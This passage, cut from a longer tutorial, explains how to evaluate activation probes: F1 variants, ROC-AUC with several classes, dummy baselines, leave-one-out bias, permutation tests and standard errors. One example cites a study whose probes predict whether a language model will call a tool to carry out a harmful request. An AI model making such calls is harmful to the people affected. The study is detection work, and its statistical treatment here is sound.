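| Truly neutral | 630 | 40 | 30 |
| Truly anger | 60 | 130 | 10 |
| Truly fear | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The probe is right about 810 of 1,000 texts, so its accuracy is 0.81. To score a single class, one treats it as positive and the other two as negative, which is one-versus-rest scoring of a jointly trained probe. F1 combines the precision P and recall R of that class:

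F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of hits, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The last denominator equals the number of texts in the class plus the number the probe assigned to it. For the fear class, this gives 2 × 50 / (100 + 90) = 0.526.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 0.863 | 0.900 | 0.881 |
| anger | 0.722 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
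| fear | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.526 |

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A probe with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

There are three common ways to combine the classes into one F1 score. Macro F1 averages the classes' F1 scores with equal weight, which gives (0.881 + 0.684 + 0.526) / 3 = 0.697. Weighted F1 weights each class by its base rate, which gives 0.806. Micro F1 adds up the hits, false alarms and misses of all classes and applies the F1 formula to the totals. Every mistake is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another, so both totals are 190, and micro F1 is 2 × 810 / (2 × 810 + 190 + 190) = 0.81. When every text has exactly one true and one predicted label, micro F1 always equals accuracy. Balanced accuracy, the average of the three recalls, is 0.683.

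The fear class lowers macro F1 the most, accounting for more than half of the gap between 0.697 and 1, although only 50 of the probe's 190 mistakes are missed fear texts. Correctly classifying ten of the fear texts that the probe now labels neutral would raise macro F1 by 0.027, compared with 0.012 for ten of the neutral texts that it now labels fear. Either change would raise accuracy by 0.010.

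Equal weighting doesn't make macro F1 independent of base rates, because precision depends on them. If each neutral text appeared ten times and the probe behaved the same way, the measures would change as follows:

| Measure | 700 neutral texts | 7,000 neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro F1 | 0.810 | 0.888 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.806 | 0.914 |
| Macro F1 | 0.697 | 0.503 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.683 | 0.683 |

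Balanced accuracy is therefore the safest of these measures for comparing datasets with different class sizes. Macro F1 has the advantage of counting each false positive against the class the probe wrongly predicted, as a user of the probe would.

### A planning probe, class by class

In one study, a baseline came close to the real probe on the common class but failed on the rare ones. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a neural network plans ahead when it plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, using the classes up, down, left, right and never.

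The player never returns to most squares, so Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead of accuracy. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games from a separate set of levels. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the network's activations. The table shows F1 for probes whose input covers a square and its eight neighbours.

| Class | Activations, layer 3 | Board only |
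|---|---|---|
| never | 0.988 | 0.929 |
| up | 0.874 | 0.330 |
| down | 0.873 | 0.346 |
| left | 0.873 | 0.353 |
| right | 0.871 | 0.352 |
| Macro F1 | 0.896 | 0.462 |

Activations improve on the score from the board alone by only 0.06 for the common class, "never", but by more than 0.5 for the four directions. The precision and recall that Bush and colleagues report for each class imply that about 80% of squares belong to "never", and that accuracy would have been about 96% with activations and 84% without. That 84% would have made the baseline look much better than it is at predicting where the player will go.

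They also merged the four directions into one class, so the probe only had to predict whether the player would return to a square. Scores rose only slightly, which suggests that the network represents both the directions and the squares on the route. A second set of probes predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off each square. On "never", the baseline scored 0.97 and the layer 3 probes scored 0.99. On the directions, the baseline scored about 0.4 and the layer 3 probes scored 0.92 to 0.93.

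To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues added the probes' class vectors to its activations while it played. One experiment used 200 levels that the network couldn't solve without extra time to compute. Adding a suitable class vector at one or two squares let it solve some of them. The effect depended on the layer. For box directions at layer 2, the probe's vectors worked no better than those of randomly initialised probes.

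### Two formulas called macro F1

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two calculations. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then applies the F1 formula to the two averages. For the invented dataset, the average precision is 0.714 and the average recall is 0.683, so the second calculation gives 0.698, compared with 0.697 from the first.

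The results are that close because precision and recall don't differ much in any class. Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula never gives the lower value, that the two agree only when precision equals recall in every class, and that the gap can approach 0.5. In one of their examples, a classifier finds all 100 members of class A but also assigns 10,000 of the 10,100 members of class B to A, so it is right about 2% of the time. Class A has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01, and class B has the reverse. Both classes have an F1 score of 0.02, so their average is also 0.02. The second formula gives 0.505, because the high recall of one class makes up for the low recall of the other.

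The choice of formula can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, making a classifier favour one class raises its score from 0.50 to 0.55 under the second formula but lowers it from 0.49 to 0.48 under the first. They recommend averaging the F1 scores and stating which formula was used. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, from the widely used Python package scikit-learn, also defines macro F1 as the average of the F1 scores.

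### The effect of the threshold

All forms of F1 depend on how the probe turns probabilities into decisions. Choosing the class with the highest probability minimises the expected number of mistakes if the probabilities are right, but it favours common classes. A text with probabilities of 0.5 for neutral, 0.1 for anger and 0.4 for fear is labelled neutral, even though 0.4 is four times the base rate of fear. Dividing each probability by the base rate of its class before comparing them would label the text as fear, and this rule maximises expected balanced accuracy.

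The best threshold for F1 is different again. If the probe labels one more text as fear, and that text has a probability p of being fear, the numerator of the F1 formula rises by 2p on average and the denominator rises by 1. The F1 for fear therefore rises on average only if p is greater than half its current value. If the current F1 is 0.526, labeling another text as fear improves it on average when p is above about 0.26.

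Suppose the researcher lowers the bar for fear, and the probe finds 15 of the fear texts it had called neutral but also moves 30 more neutral texts to fear:

| | Highest probability wins | Lower bar for fear |
|---|---|---|
| Fear texts found | 50 | 65 |
| Neutral texts called fear | 30 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.795 |
| Macro F1 | 0.697 | 0.701 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.683 | 0.719 |

Changing a probe's decision thresholds can change its macro F1 without changing the probe or its ROC-AUC. A small difference in macro F1 between two probes may therefore come only from their thresholds, unless the researcher set the thresholds for both probes by the same rule on training data.

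### Undefined scores and averages over folds

If a probe never predicts a class, its precision for that class is 0/0. Bush and colleagues had a baseline that saw only one square of the board and never predicted up, down or left. They list its precision for those classes as 1 and its F1 as 0. The F1 is correct whatever value is used for the precision, because the formula based on counts gives 0 whenever there are misses and no hits. But the second macro formula uses the precision, so it would give this baseline 0.37 with a precision of 1 and 0.23 with a precision of 0, while the average of the F1 scores is 0.23 either way.

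F1 is undefined only if a class appears in neither the true nor the predicted labels. scikit-learn then sets it to 0 by default and issues a warning. Suppose a fold contains no fear texts, the probe correctly predicts none, and its F1 scores for neutral and anger are 0.88 and 0.68. Macro F1 for the fold is 0.52 if fear counts as 0, and 0.78 if fear is left out, which scikit-learn also allows. But if fear is left out, a single text misclassified as fear would give that class a defined F1 of 0 and lower macro F1 to about 0.52.

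Calculating F1 once for the pooled predictions of all folds avoids this problem, as long as the class occurs somewhere in the dataset. It also avoids a bias that arises even when every fold contains every class. Suppose the five probes from five-fold cross-validation differ in how readily they predict fear:

| Fold | Fear texts | Predicted fear | Hits | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 0.60 |
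| 2 | 20 | 24 | 13 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Pooled | 100 | 90 | 50 | 0.526 |

The average over folds is 0.505, about 0.02 below the pooled value.

In *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022) found a significant bias of this kind in research on facial expressions that last half a second or less. Their own test confirmed an earlier demonstration by Forman and Scholz. Each of the 68 people in their data formed one fold, with six or seven clips on average, so many folds will lack at least one of the three emotion classes. If a missing class counts as 0, even a perfect classifier gets a macro F1 of only 0.67 on a fold with two classes. Micro and weighted F1 were higher than macro F1 in the same test, as expected with uneven classes. Varanka and colleagues recommend pooling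 the predictions from all folds and computing F1 once. Pooling is safer for F1 than for ROC-AUC because F1 uses only the classifier's final decisions.

### ROC-AUC with several classes

Two methods extend ROC-AUC to more than two classes. One-versus-rest takes the probability of each class as a score, computes how well it separates that class from all other texts, and averages the results over all K classes. One-versus-one compares each pair of classes using only the texts in those two classes. For anger and fear, it computes one ROC-AUC from the probability of anger and another from the probability of fear, and takes the mean. It then averages these means over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

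Both methods work for a softmax probe and for separately trained ones. With softmax, the scores must be the probabilities, not the sums z_k, because adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the order in which z_k ranks the texts.

Two-class ROC-AUC doesn't depend on base rates, so it may seem that an equally weighted average wouldn't either. But as the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score* warns, the one-versus-rest version does, because class sizes determine what the "rest" consists of. Suppose the probability of fear separates fear from neutral with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 and fear from anger with 0.70. Fear against the rest then scores

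(700 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.70) / 900 = 0.856

With 7,000 neutral texts, it would score 0.894, although the probe would be no better at either distinction. The next table extends the example to all classes. It assumes that the probability of anger separates anger from neutral with a score of 0.90 and anger from fear with 0.75, and that the probability of neutral separates neutral from anger with 0.90 and neutral from fear with 0.92.

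| Multi-class ROC-AUC | 700 neutral texts | 7,000 neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest, equal weights | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| One-versus-rest, weighted by base rate | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| One-versus-one, equal weights | 0.845 | 0.845 |

Only the equally weighted one-versus-one average is unaffected, since each of its comparisons involves just two classes. It is also the lowest of the three, because it gives a third of the weight to the pair that the probe separates worst. Anger against fear scores 0.725, while neutral scores 0.90 against anger and 0.91 against fear. This probe is good at telling emotional texts from neutral ones but much worse at telling anger from fear. With only three classes, all three pair scores are easy to report next to the average.

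## What would a classifier score that ignores the activations?

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell from the score alone. The easiest comparison is with a dummy classifier, which ignores its input and predicts from the class proportions or at random. If one class makes up 88% of the examples, a dummy that always predicts that class is 88% accurate, slightly better than Belinkov's probe.

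### The standard dummies

The usual implementation is scikit-learn's *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*. It takes the same training data as the probe but uses only the labels.

| Setting | Predicted class | Predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| most_frequent | the largest class in the training data | 1 for that class, 0 for the others |
| prior (the default) | the same | the class proportions, for every example |
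| stratified | a random draw from the class proportions | 1 for the class drawn, 0 for the others |
| uniform | a random draw with equal chances | equal for all classes |
| constant | a class that the researcher names | 1 for that class, 0 for the others |

The first two settings differ only on measures that use probabilities, such as log loss. Log loss is the average of −log p over all texts, where p is the probability given to a text's correct class. In the invented dataset, constant class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a log loss of 0.80. The most_frequent setting gives 300 texts a probability of 0 for their correct class, so its log loss is infinite unless the software caps it.

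### Working out the scores from the base rates

Nobody has to run a dummy to know its expected score. Let π_k be the base rate of class k and q_k the share of texts that the dummy assigns to it. The dummy's predictions have nothing to do with the true labels, so on average a share π_k q_k of all texts both belong to class k and get that label. It follows that

accuracy = π₁q₁ + … + π_K q_K

recall of class k = q_k, precision of class k = π_k

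F1 of class k = 2π_k q_k / (π_k + q_k)

Since the q_k add up to 1, balanced accuracy is always 1/K, whatever the dummy does.

A classifier that guesses labels at random, using the class proportions in the invented dataset, has an expected accuracy of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. A classifier that always predicts neutral has an accuracy of 0.70. Its F1 is 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.82 for neutral and 0 for the other two classes, so its macro F1 is 0.27.

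| Dummy | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | F1 for fear | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Draws from the class proportions | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Uniform draws | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Always fear | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

The F1 formula is exact if the dummy assigns a fixed number of texts to each class. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) defines its two-class dummies this way because it makes F1 proportional to the number of true positives. scikit-learn draws each prediction separately, so the number of texts assigned to each class varies a little, but with 1,000 texts this hardly changes the average F1.

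The strongest dummy classifier depends on the measure. For accuracy, it always predicts the largest class. For the F1 of a single class, it always predicts that class and scores 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of examples in that class. When half of the examples are positive, always predicting positive gives an F1 of 0.67, so a probe with an F1 of 0.65 does worse than the dummy. In one example by van de Bijl and colleagues, 139 of 303 patients have heart disease, and predicting heart disease for everyone gives an F1 of 0.629. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier both scored lower, though the test set had only about 30 patients.

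For macro F1, the best strategy that ignores the activations is to guess classes at random in proportion to their base rates. Let π_k be the base rate of class k and q_k the fraction of predictions assigned to it. Moving some predictions from one class to another raises macro F1 as long as π_k / (π_k + q_k) is higher for the class that receives them. When q_k = π_k for every class, this ratio is ½ for all of them, so moving predictions no longer raises the score. Each class then has an F1 equal to its base rate, and the average over K classes is 1/K. A probe therefore has to beat a macro F1 of 0.33 with three classes and 0.20 with five, however uneven the classes are. Comparing its macro F1 only with that of a dummy that always predicts the most frequent class makes the probe look slightly better than it should.

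*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that, with two classes, no way of guessing without the inputs has a higher expected score than the best of van de Bijl and colleagues' dummy classifiers. This is true for any measure that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for more than two classes.

A constant dummy classifier has a ROC-AUC of exactly 0.5, while a random one averages 0.5. If a test fold has 20 fear texts and 180 others, a dummy that draws labels at random in those proportions has a ROC-AUC for fear with a standard error of about 0.035. Running the random dummy therefore gives only a noisy estimate of the known value, 0.5.

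Accuracy takes more care to interpret when the training and test data have different class proportions. Suppose a fear probe trained on the forum posts is tested on a set in which 80% of the texts express fear. The most-frequent-class dummy always predicts "no fear", because fear is rare in the forum posts, so it scores 20%. A fairer baseline is a dummy that always predicts fear, which would score 80%.

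### How to report the margin

The probe in the previous section classified 81% of the invented texts correctly, 11 percentage points more than the strongest dummy. This raw difference is easy to understand, but its maximum depends on the base rates. Here the strongest dummy scores 70%, so no probe can beat it by more than 30 points.

A second way to report the margin is the share of the remaining error that the probe removes,

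(score − dummy) / (1 − dummy)

which is 0.11 / 0.30, or 37%, for this probe. The two ways can give rather different impressions. In Elazar and colleagues' study of BERT, the probe for phrase starts gained 26 points over guessing and the probe for named entities only 7. Guessing left much less room for improvement on named entities, however, so the two probes removed similar shares of the remaining error, 63% and 53%.

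The same formula works for other measures:

| Measure | Probe | Strongest dummy | Difference | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.700 | 0.110 | 0.367 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.683 | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.525 |
| Macro F1 | 0.697 | 0.333 | 0.364 | 0.546 |

For ROC-AUC it reduces to 2 × ROC-AUC − 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.8.

A perfect score may be impossible if some labels are ambiguous. Belinkov notes that some researchers also compare probes with an upper bound, such as human performance. If the dummy classifier scores 70%, the probe 81% and people 90% on the same texts, the probe has gained 11 of the 20 points between the dummy and people, or 55%.

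Cohen's kappa is a common score that corrects accuracy for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the probe's accuracy, and p_e is the accuracy of a dummy that assigns the same share of texts to each class as the probe does, but at random. The probe assigned 730 texts to neutral, 180 to anger and 90 to fear, so

p_e = 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.556

and κ = (0.810 − 0.556) / 0.444 = 0.57. Kappa is 0 on average for a dummy and 1 for a perfect probe.

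The 0.57 is higher than the 0.37 because it compares the probe with a weaker dummy. Always predicting neutral is right 70% of the time, while guessing at random, with each class predicted as often as the probe predicts it, is right only 55.6% of the time. A probe can therefore have a positive kappa and still be less accurate than a dummy that always predicts the most frequent class.

Unlike balanced accuracy, kappa changes with the base rates. If each neutral text appeared ten times, kappa would fall from 0.57 to 0.28, and the probe's accuracy of 0.888 would be below the 0.959 from always predicting neutral.

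### The leave-one-out trap

Researchers often balance their classes exactly, for example by pairing each true statement with a false one. A dummy classifier that always predicts the most frequent class in its training data should then score 50%, but it scores 0% under leave-one-out cross-validation.

With 100 fear texts and 100 others, holding out a fear text leaves 99 fear texts and 100 others in the training data, so the dummy wrongly predicts "other". Holding out one of the others makes fear the majority, so the dummy wrongly predicts fear. It therefore misclassifies all 200 texts.

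Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, considered a classifier that always predicts the most common species in its training data. The dataset had 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The classifier should be right a third of the time, but its leave-one-out estimate is 0%, because holding out an iris makes its species the least common in the training data. Every fold gives the same result, so the standard deviation is also 0% and the estimate looks stable. Random hold-outs have a milder form of the problem. When Kohavi repeatedly set aside a third of the irises without stratifying, the classifier averaged 21.68%, because the species most common in the training part is always underrepresented in the test part.

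Running the dummy classifier this way gives a baseline that is far too low. A probe that has learned nothing and is right half the time would seem to beat it by 50 percentage points.

A regularised probe that finds little signal can also get a pooled leave-one-out ROC-AUC well below 0.5, because it predicts close to the training share of positives. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tested regularised logistic regression on random features with random labels and pooled the leave-one-out predictions. The average ROC-AUC was 0.23 instead of 0.5. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose predictions stay less close to the training average, both scored 0.48. A dummy classifier that outputs the negative of the training share of positives scores 1.0 on any dataset.

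Austin and colleagues also found that the bias can make weaker regularisation look better than it is, because a weakly regularised model's predictions are further from the training average. Researchers who use leave-one-out to choose a probe's regularisation penalty may therefore choose too weak a penalty.

Stratification solves the problem only if every fold can have exactly the same class proportions. When Austin and colleagues left out five examples at a time, the average ROC-AUC on random data was 0.50 with 20% positives, but it stayed below 0.45 with 10%, because each fold would have needed half a positive example. They instead propose removing a random training example of the opposite class each time one example is held out. In the fear example, this always leaves 99 texts of each class, so a dummy classifier that always breaks ties the same way is right half of the time. On 49 real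 datasets, the correction raised the median ROC-AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

For the dummy's own score, the simplest solution is to calculate it from the base rates.

### High accuracies next to the majority class

*PRISM*, a paper by Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (unrelated to the code audit of the same name), trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would call a software tool to carry out a harmful request. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

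| Model | Probe's accuracy | Always the larger class | Probe's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.83% | 99.92% | 96.91% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 83.21% | 87.57% | 85.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.39% | 67.49% | 73.66% |

Only the least accurate probe beats its dummy, the classifier that ignores the activations. It scores 5.9 points higher, which removes 18% of the dummy's error. The most accurate probe falls furthest below its dummy.

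The results look much better on balanced accuracy, where a dummy would score 50%. For Ministral this is reasonable, because the figures imply that the probe caught about 88% of the harmful calls and raised a false alarm on about 17% of the other responses. That is far better than guessing, although the probe makes more mistakes overall than a dummy that never raises an alarm.

For Qwen, balanced accuracy is misleading too. Only two of its 2,560 responses contained a harmful call. The scores imply that the probe flagged 160 responses, including both of these, so its precision was about 1% and its kappa 0.02. The responses came from only 80 prompts, with 32 responses each, and all responses to one prompt share the same activations, so the probe had flagged just five prompts. If both harmful calls came from the same prompt, five prompts picked at random would include it one time in 16. Bonás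 and colleagues also chose the best of 32 layers by balanced accuracy on these responses. They acknowledge that two positive responses from one family of scenarios make this validation set unreliable.

A result in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) holds up better. Of the factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B failed to answer correctly, it refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. A probe that used only two principal components of the activations distinguished these outcomes with 86.9% accuracy. Always predicting a wrong answer would be 73.2% accurate, so the probe gains 13.7 points, which removes about half of the baseline's error. A probe on 16 components reached a balanced accuracy of 0.874 and a ROC-AUC of 0.944 at its best layer, which confirms that it wasn't simply favouring the larger class.

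A probe can also fall below the dummy's accuracy after a change that makes it more useful. The probe for the invented dataset finds 50 of the 100 fear texts and raises 40 false alarms, so it is 91.0% accurate at detecting fear. A dummy that never predicts fear is 90.0% accurate. With the lower threshold for fear from the previous section, the probe finds 65 fear texts with 70 false alarms, and its accuracy drops to 89.5%. Its F1 for fear rises from 0.53 to 0.55, while the best dummy scores 0.18. Lower accuracy than a dummy therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack the information, especially when the target is rare.

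### What beating a dummy rules out

If a probe beats the strongest dummy on new examples by more than chance would explain, then class proportions don't account for its score. Shuffled-label runs can test whether the margin is that large. If it is, the probe's predictions must vary with the activations in a way related to the target. This is a weak test, and passing it doesn't show where the relationship comes from.

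In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model distinguished prompts that derail the model's response from other prompts with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. The expected score of a dummy classifier is no more than 0.5. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had never produced the derailed responses. The paper's explanation is that the derailing prompts are more ambiguous, and that any competent model represents this ambiguity. Much of the probe's advantage over a dummy therefore came from the ambiguity of the prompts rather than from anything specific to the larger model.

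A classifier that sees only the input text can score nearly as well as a probe. One of Kazei's probes predicted whether a question was about events after the model's training data ended. Its accuracy was 98.2%, 36 points above always guessing the majority class. But nearly all the questions about later events mention a year, and a text-only baseline scored about 95%. Part of a probe's score may also come from its own capacity to learn the task, which control tasks are designed to measure.

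## Is the gap over chance larger than luck would give?

Someone who tosses a coin to classify 100 texts, split evenly between two classes, gets 50 right on average. But they get at least 59 right about 4.4% of the time, and at least 58 right about 6.7% of the time. So a probe needs at least 59 correct answers to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With more test texts, a smaller gap over 50% accuracy is enough.

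| Balanced test texts | Correct answers needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% |

This calculation, called a binomial test, treats every answer as an independent coin toss. That is reasonable if the probe was trained on other data and the test texts are unrelated to one another. Cross-validated predictions aren't independent in this way, because each text helps train probes that classify other texts.

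Suppose 100 texts form 50 pairs with nearly identical activations, a coin toss decides each text's label, and a leave-one-out probe gives each text the label of its twin. Both predictions for a pair are right if its labels agree and wrong if they differ. This probe gets 59 or more right about 10% of the time, although the labels are meaningless. Keeping twins in the same fold would solve the problem here, but texts in different folds usually resemble each other somewhat, which has a weaker effect of the same kind.

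### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test finds out what luck would give by running the procedure on meaningless labels. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, use it to assess whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. For the invented dataset, it works like this:

1. Run the whole procedure with the true labels and note the score.
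2. Shuffle the labels among the texts and leave the activations alone. There are still 700 neutral, 200 anger and 100 fear labels, but most now belong to the wrong texts.
3. Repeat every step that uses the labels: dealing the texts into stratified folds, choosing the layer and penalty, training, and testing against the shuffled labels.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 R times, and count the runs that score at least as high as the run with the true labels. Call this number r.
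5. Compute p = (r + 1) / (R + 1).

If 4 of 999 shuffled runs reach the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis that the labels have nothing to do with the activations. Under that hypothesis, the true order of the labels is like any random shuffle, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 scores. The probability that it ranks among the top r + 1 is then (r + 1) / (R + 1). The comparison is fair even when the scores are biased, because the shuffled runs have the same biases as the real one. When leave-one-out lowers an uninformative probe's ROC-AUC to 0.23, the shuffled scores will centre on 0.23 too.

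*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using r/R as the p-value instead of (r + 1)/(R + 1) produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles, r/R is at most 0.05 when r is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, under the null hypothesis. The formula (r + 1)/(R + 1) is at most 0.05 only when r = 0, which happens 4.8% of the time.

The smallest p-value that R shuffles can give is 1/(R + 1), so 200 shuffles can't get below 1/201, or about 0.005. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, ran 200 shuffles for each of ten tests. The probes predicted a sentence's state of mind, either as a number or as one of seven tiers, from the activations or embeddings of five models. All ten p-values were 0.00498, although the weighted F1 for the tiers ranged from 0.57 to 0.72. No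 shuffled run did as well as the real one in any test, so the p-values can't show which result is the strongest.

Near the threshold, the number of shuffles also affects the precision of the estimated p-value. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and about 0.007 with 999.

As with the search over layers, the shuffled runs should repeat every choice that depended on the labels. In one case, Zhao's shuffled runs kept layer 24 of a Qwen model, which was chosen in a preliminary sweep partly because it predicted the annotations well. Repeating every choice can be slow, though. The nested cross-validation described earlier takes 5,605 fits, and 999 shuffles would take 5.6 million more. Fixing the layer and penalty in advance cuts the total to about 5,000.

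The labels can also be shuffled only at the test stage, without retraining the probe. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) describes this version as a test of whether one particular classifier beats chance, whereas retraining after each shuffle tests whether any such classifier can be learned. The quicker version suits a finished detector, and the full version suits a researcher who wants to know whether the activations contain information about the target.

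### Shuffling when examples come in groups

Suppose again that the 1,000 texts describe 250 situations in four wordings each, all with the same label. With random folds, a probe can score well by recognising situations. If the researcher shuffles the labels text by text, the wordings of one situation get different labels, and recognising it no longer helps. The shuffled scores fall to chance, and the test gives a tiny p-value even if the activations contain no general information about fear.

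Shuffling the labels of whole situations fixes this, because all four wordings of a situation still share a label. Recognising situations then helps the classifier as much in the shuffled runs as in the real one. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) uses this method, with groups called buckets.

But whole-group shuffling needs enough groups. With six situations, three of fear and three of calm, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping "fear" and "calm" everywhere gives the same score as the true labels, because a retrained probe separates the two groups of situations equally well. So at least 2 of the 20 assignments match the real score, and p can't fall below 0.10, however many wordings or shuffles are used.

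If the labels differ within each group, as when every question appears once with a planted error and once without, the researcher should shuffle the labels within each group. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), which uses classifiers to check statistical simulations, proves that shuffling labels within each batch of related examples gives a valid test in its setting, and shows that shuffling across batches doesn't.

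Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, needed a third method. They trained a linear classifier on activations to predict whether a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different question. The training set had 18 scenarios with eight prompts each, and one scenario could contain several labels. For each shuffle, they randomly recoded the four labels separately in each scenario, so prompts from the same scenario that had shared a label still shared one. In one scenario, for example, every "favours" might become "unresolved" and every "unresolved" might become "challenges".

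Kong and Li refitted the classifier for each of 1,000 recodings of the training labels and tested it on 98 separate prompts, whose labels they left unchanged. With the true training labels, balanced accuracy was between 0.654 and 0.659 in three language models, while a dummy classifier would score at most 0.33. No recoding did as well, so p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001. They fixed the layer and penalty beforehand, so they had no search to repeat in the main test. In a further analysis, they chose the penalty from the data and repeated that choice within every shuffle.

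### The spread across folds is not a standard error

A permutation test shows whether a score is better than chance, but not how precise the score is. Many papers give a mean and standard deviation across folds, such as 0.88 ± 0.03. The standard deviation describes how much the score varies from fold to fold, but readers often mistake it for the uncertainty of the mean.

Dividing the standard deviation by √K, as one would for K independent measurements, usually makes the uncertainty look too small. In five-fold cross-validation of the invented dataset, any two training sets of 800 texts have 600 texts in common. If those 600 happen to be unusually informative, both probes benefit. If J scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

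variance of the mean = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

but the sample variance S² across the scores estimates only σ²(1 − ρ). When all the probes are lucky together, the mean rises and the spread stays the same, so nothing in the spread reveals the luck.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) prove in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run for every distribution of data. They add in the conference version that naive estimates may be far too low.

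Approximate corrections do exist. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied repeated random splits and proposed

corrected variance = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × S²

where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training parts. To get there, they pretend that a classifier's error on an example depends on the size of the training set but not on which examples it contains. The correlation between two scores is then n_test / (n_test + n_train), and putting that in place of ρ gives the formula.

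Suppose the five folds give ROC-AUCs for fear of 0.88, 0.91, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.87. The mean is 0.88 and S is 0.027. The table shows both standard errors and how they would change if more repetitions left S unchanged.

| Scheme | Scores | S/√J | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold | 5 | 0.012 | 0.018 |
| Repeated 10 times | 50 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Repeated 100 times | 500 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

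The naive standard error shrinks towards zero as the number of repetitions grows, even though the dataset still has only 1,000 texts. The corrected standard error can't fall below half of S.

Nadeau and Bengio checked several tests on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset. At a nominal false positive rate of 10%, the uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected true null hypotheses far too often. In the larger simulations, with a tenth of the data held out each time, the corrected test rejected them about 10% of the time or slightly less.

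The formula fits ordinary k-fold cross-validation less well because the test sets never overlap. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) analyses a different statistic averaged over folds. In one case with many variables and at least three folds, the correction overstates the variance, while the uncorrected formula understates it whenever the fold estimates are positively correlated. The paper also warns that correcting the variance doesn't help if the estimate doesn't follow a bell curve.

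### Resampling the test examples

The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. The researcher saves the prediction for every test text, then draws a new sample of the texts with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher computes the score on this sample and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

Related texts also have to stay together when estimating uncertainty. The example probe found 50 of 100 fear texts. If the texts are independent, its recall has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If they are four wordings each of 25 situations, and the probe gets all four wordings of a situation right or all four wrong, the standard error is 10 points. Resampling whole situations instead of single texts accounts for this. Kong and Li's 98 test prompts form 49 pairs, so they drew 49 pairs at random,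 with replacement, 2,000 times. The interval for the first model's balanced accuracy of 0.659 ran from 0.565 to 0.754.

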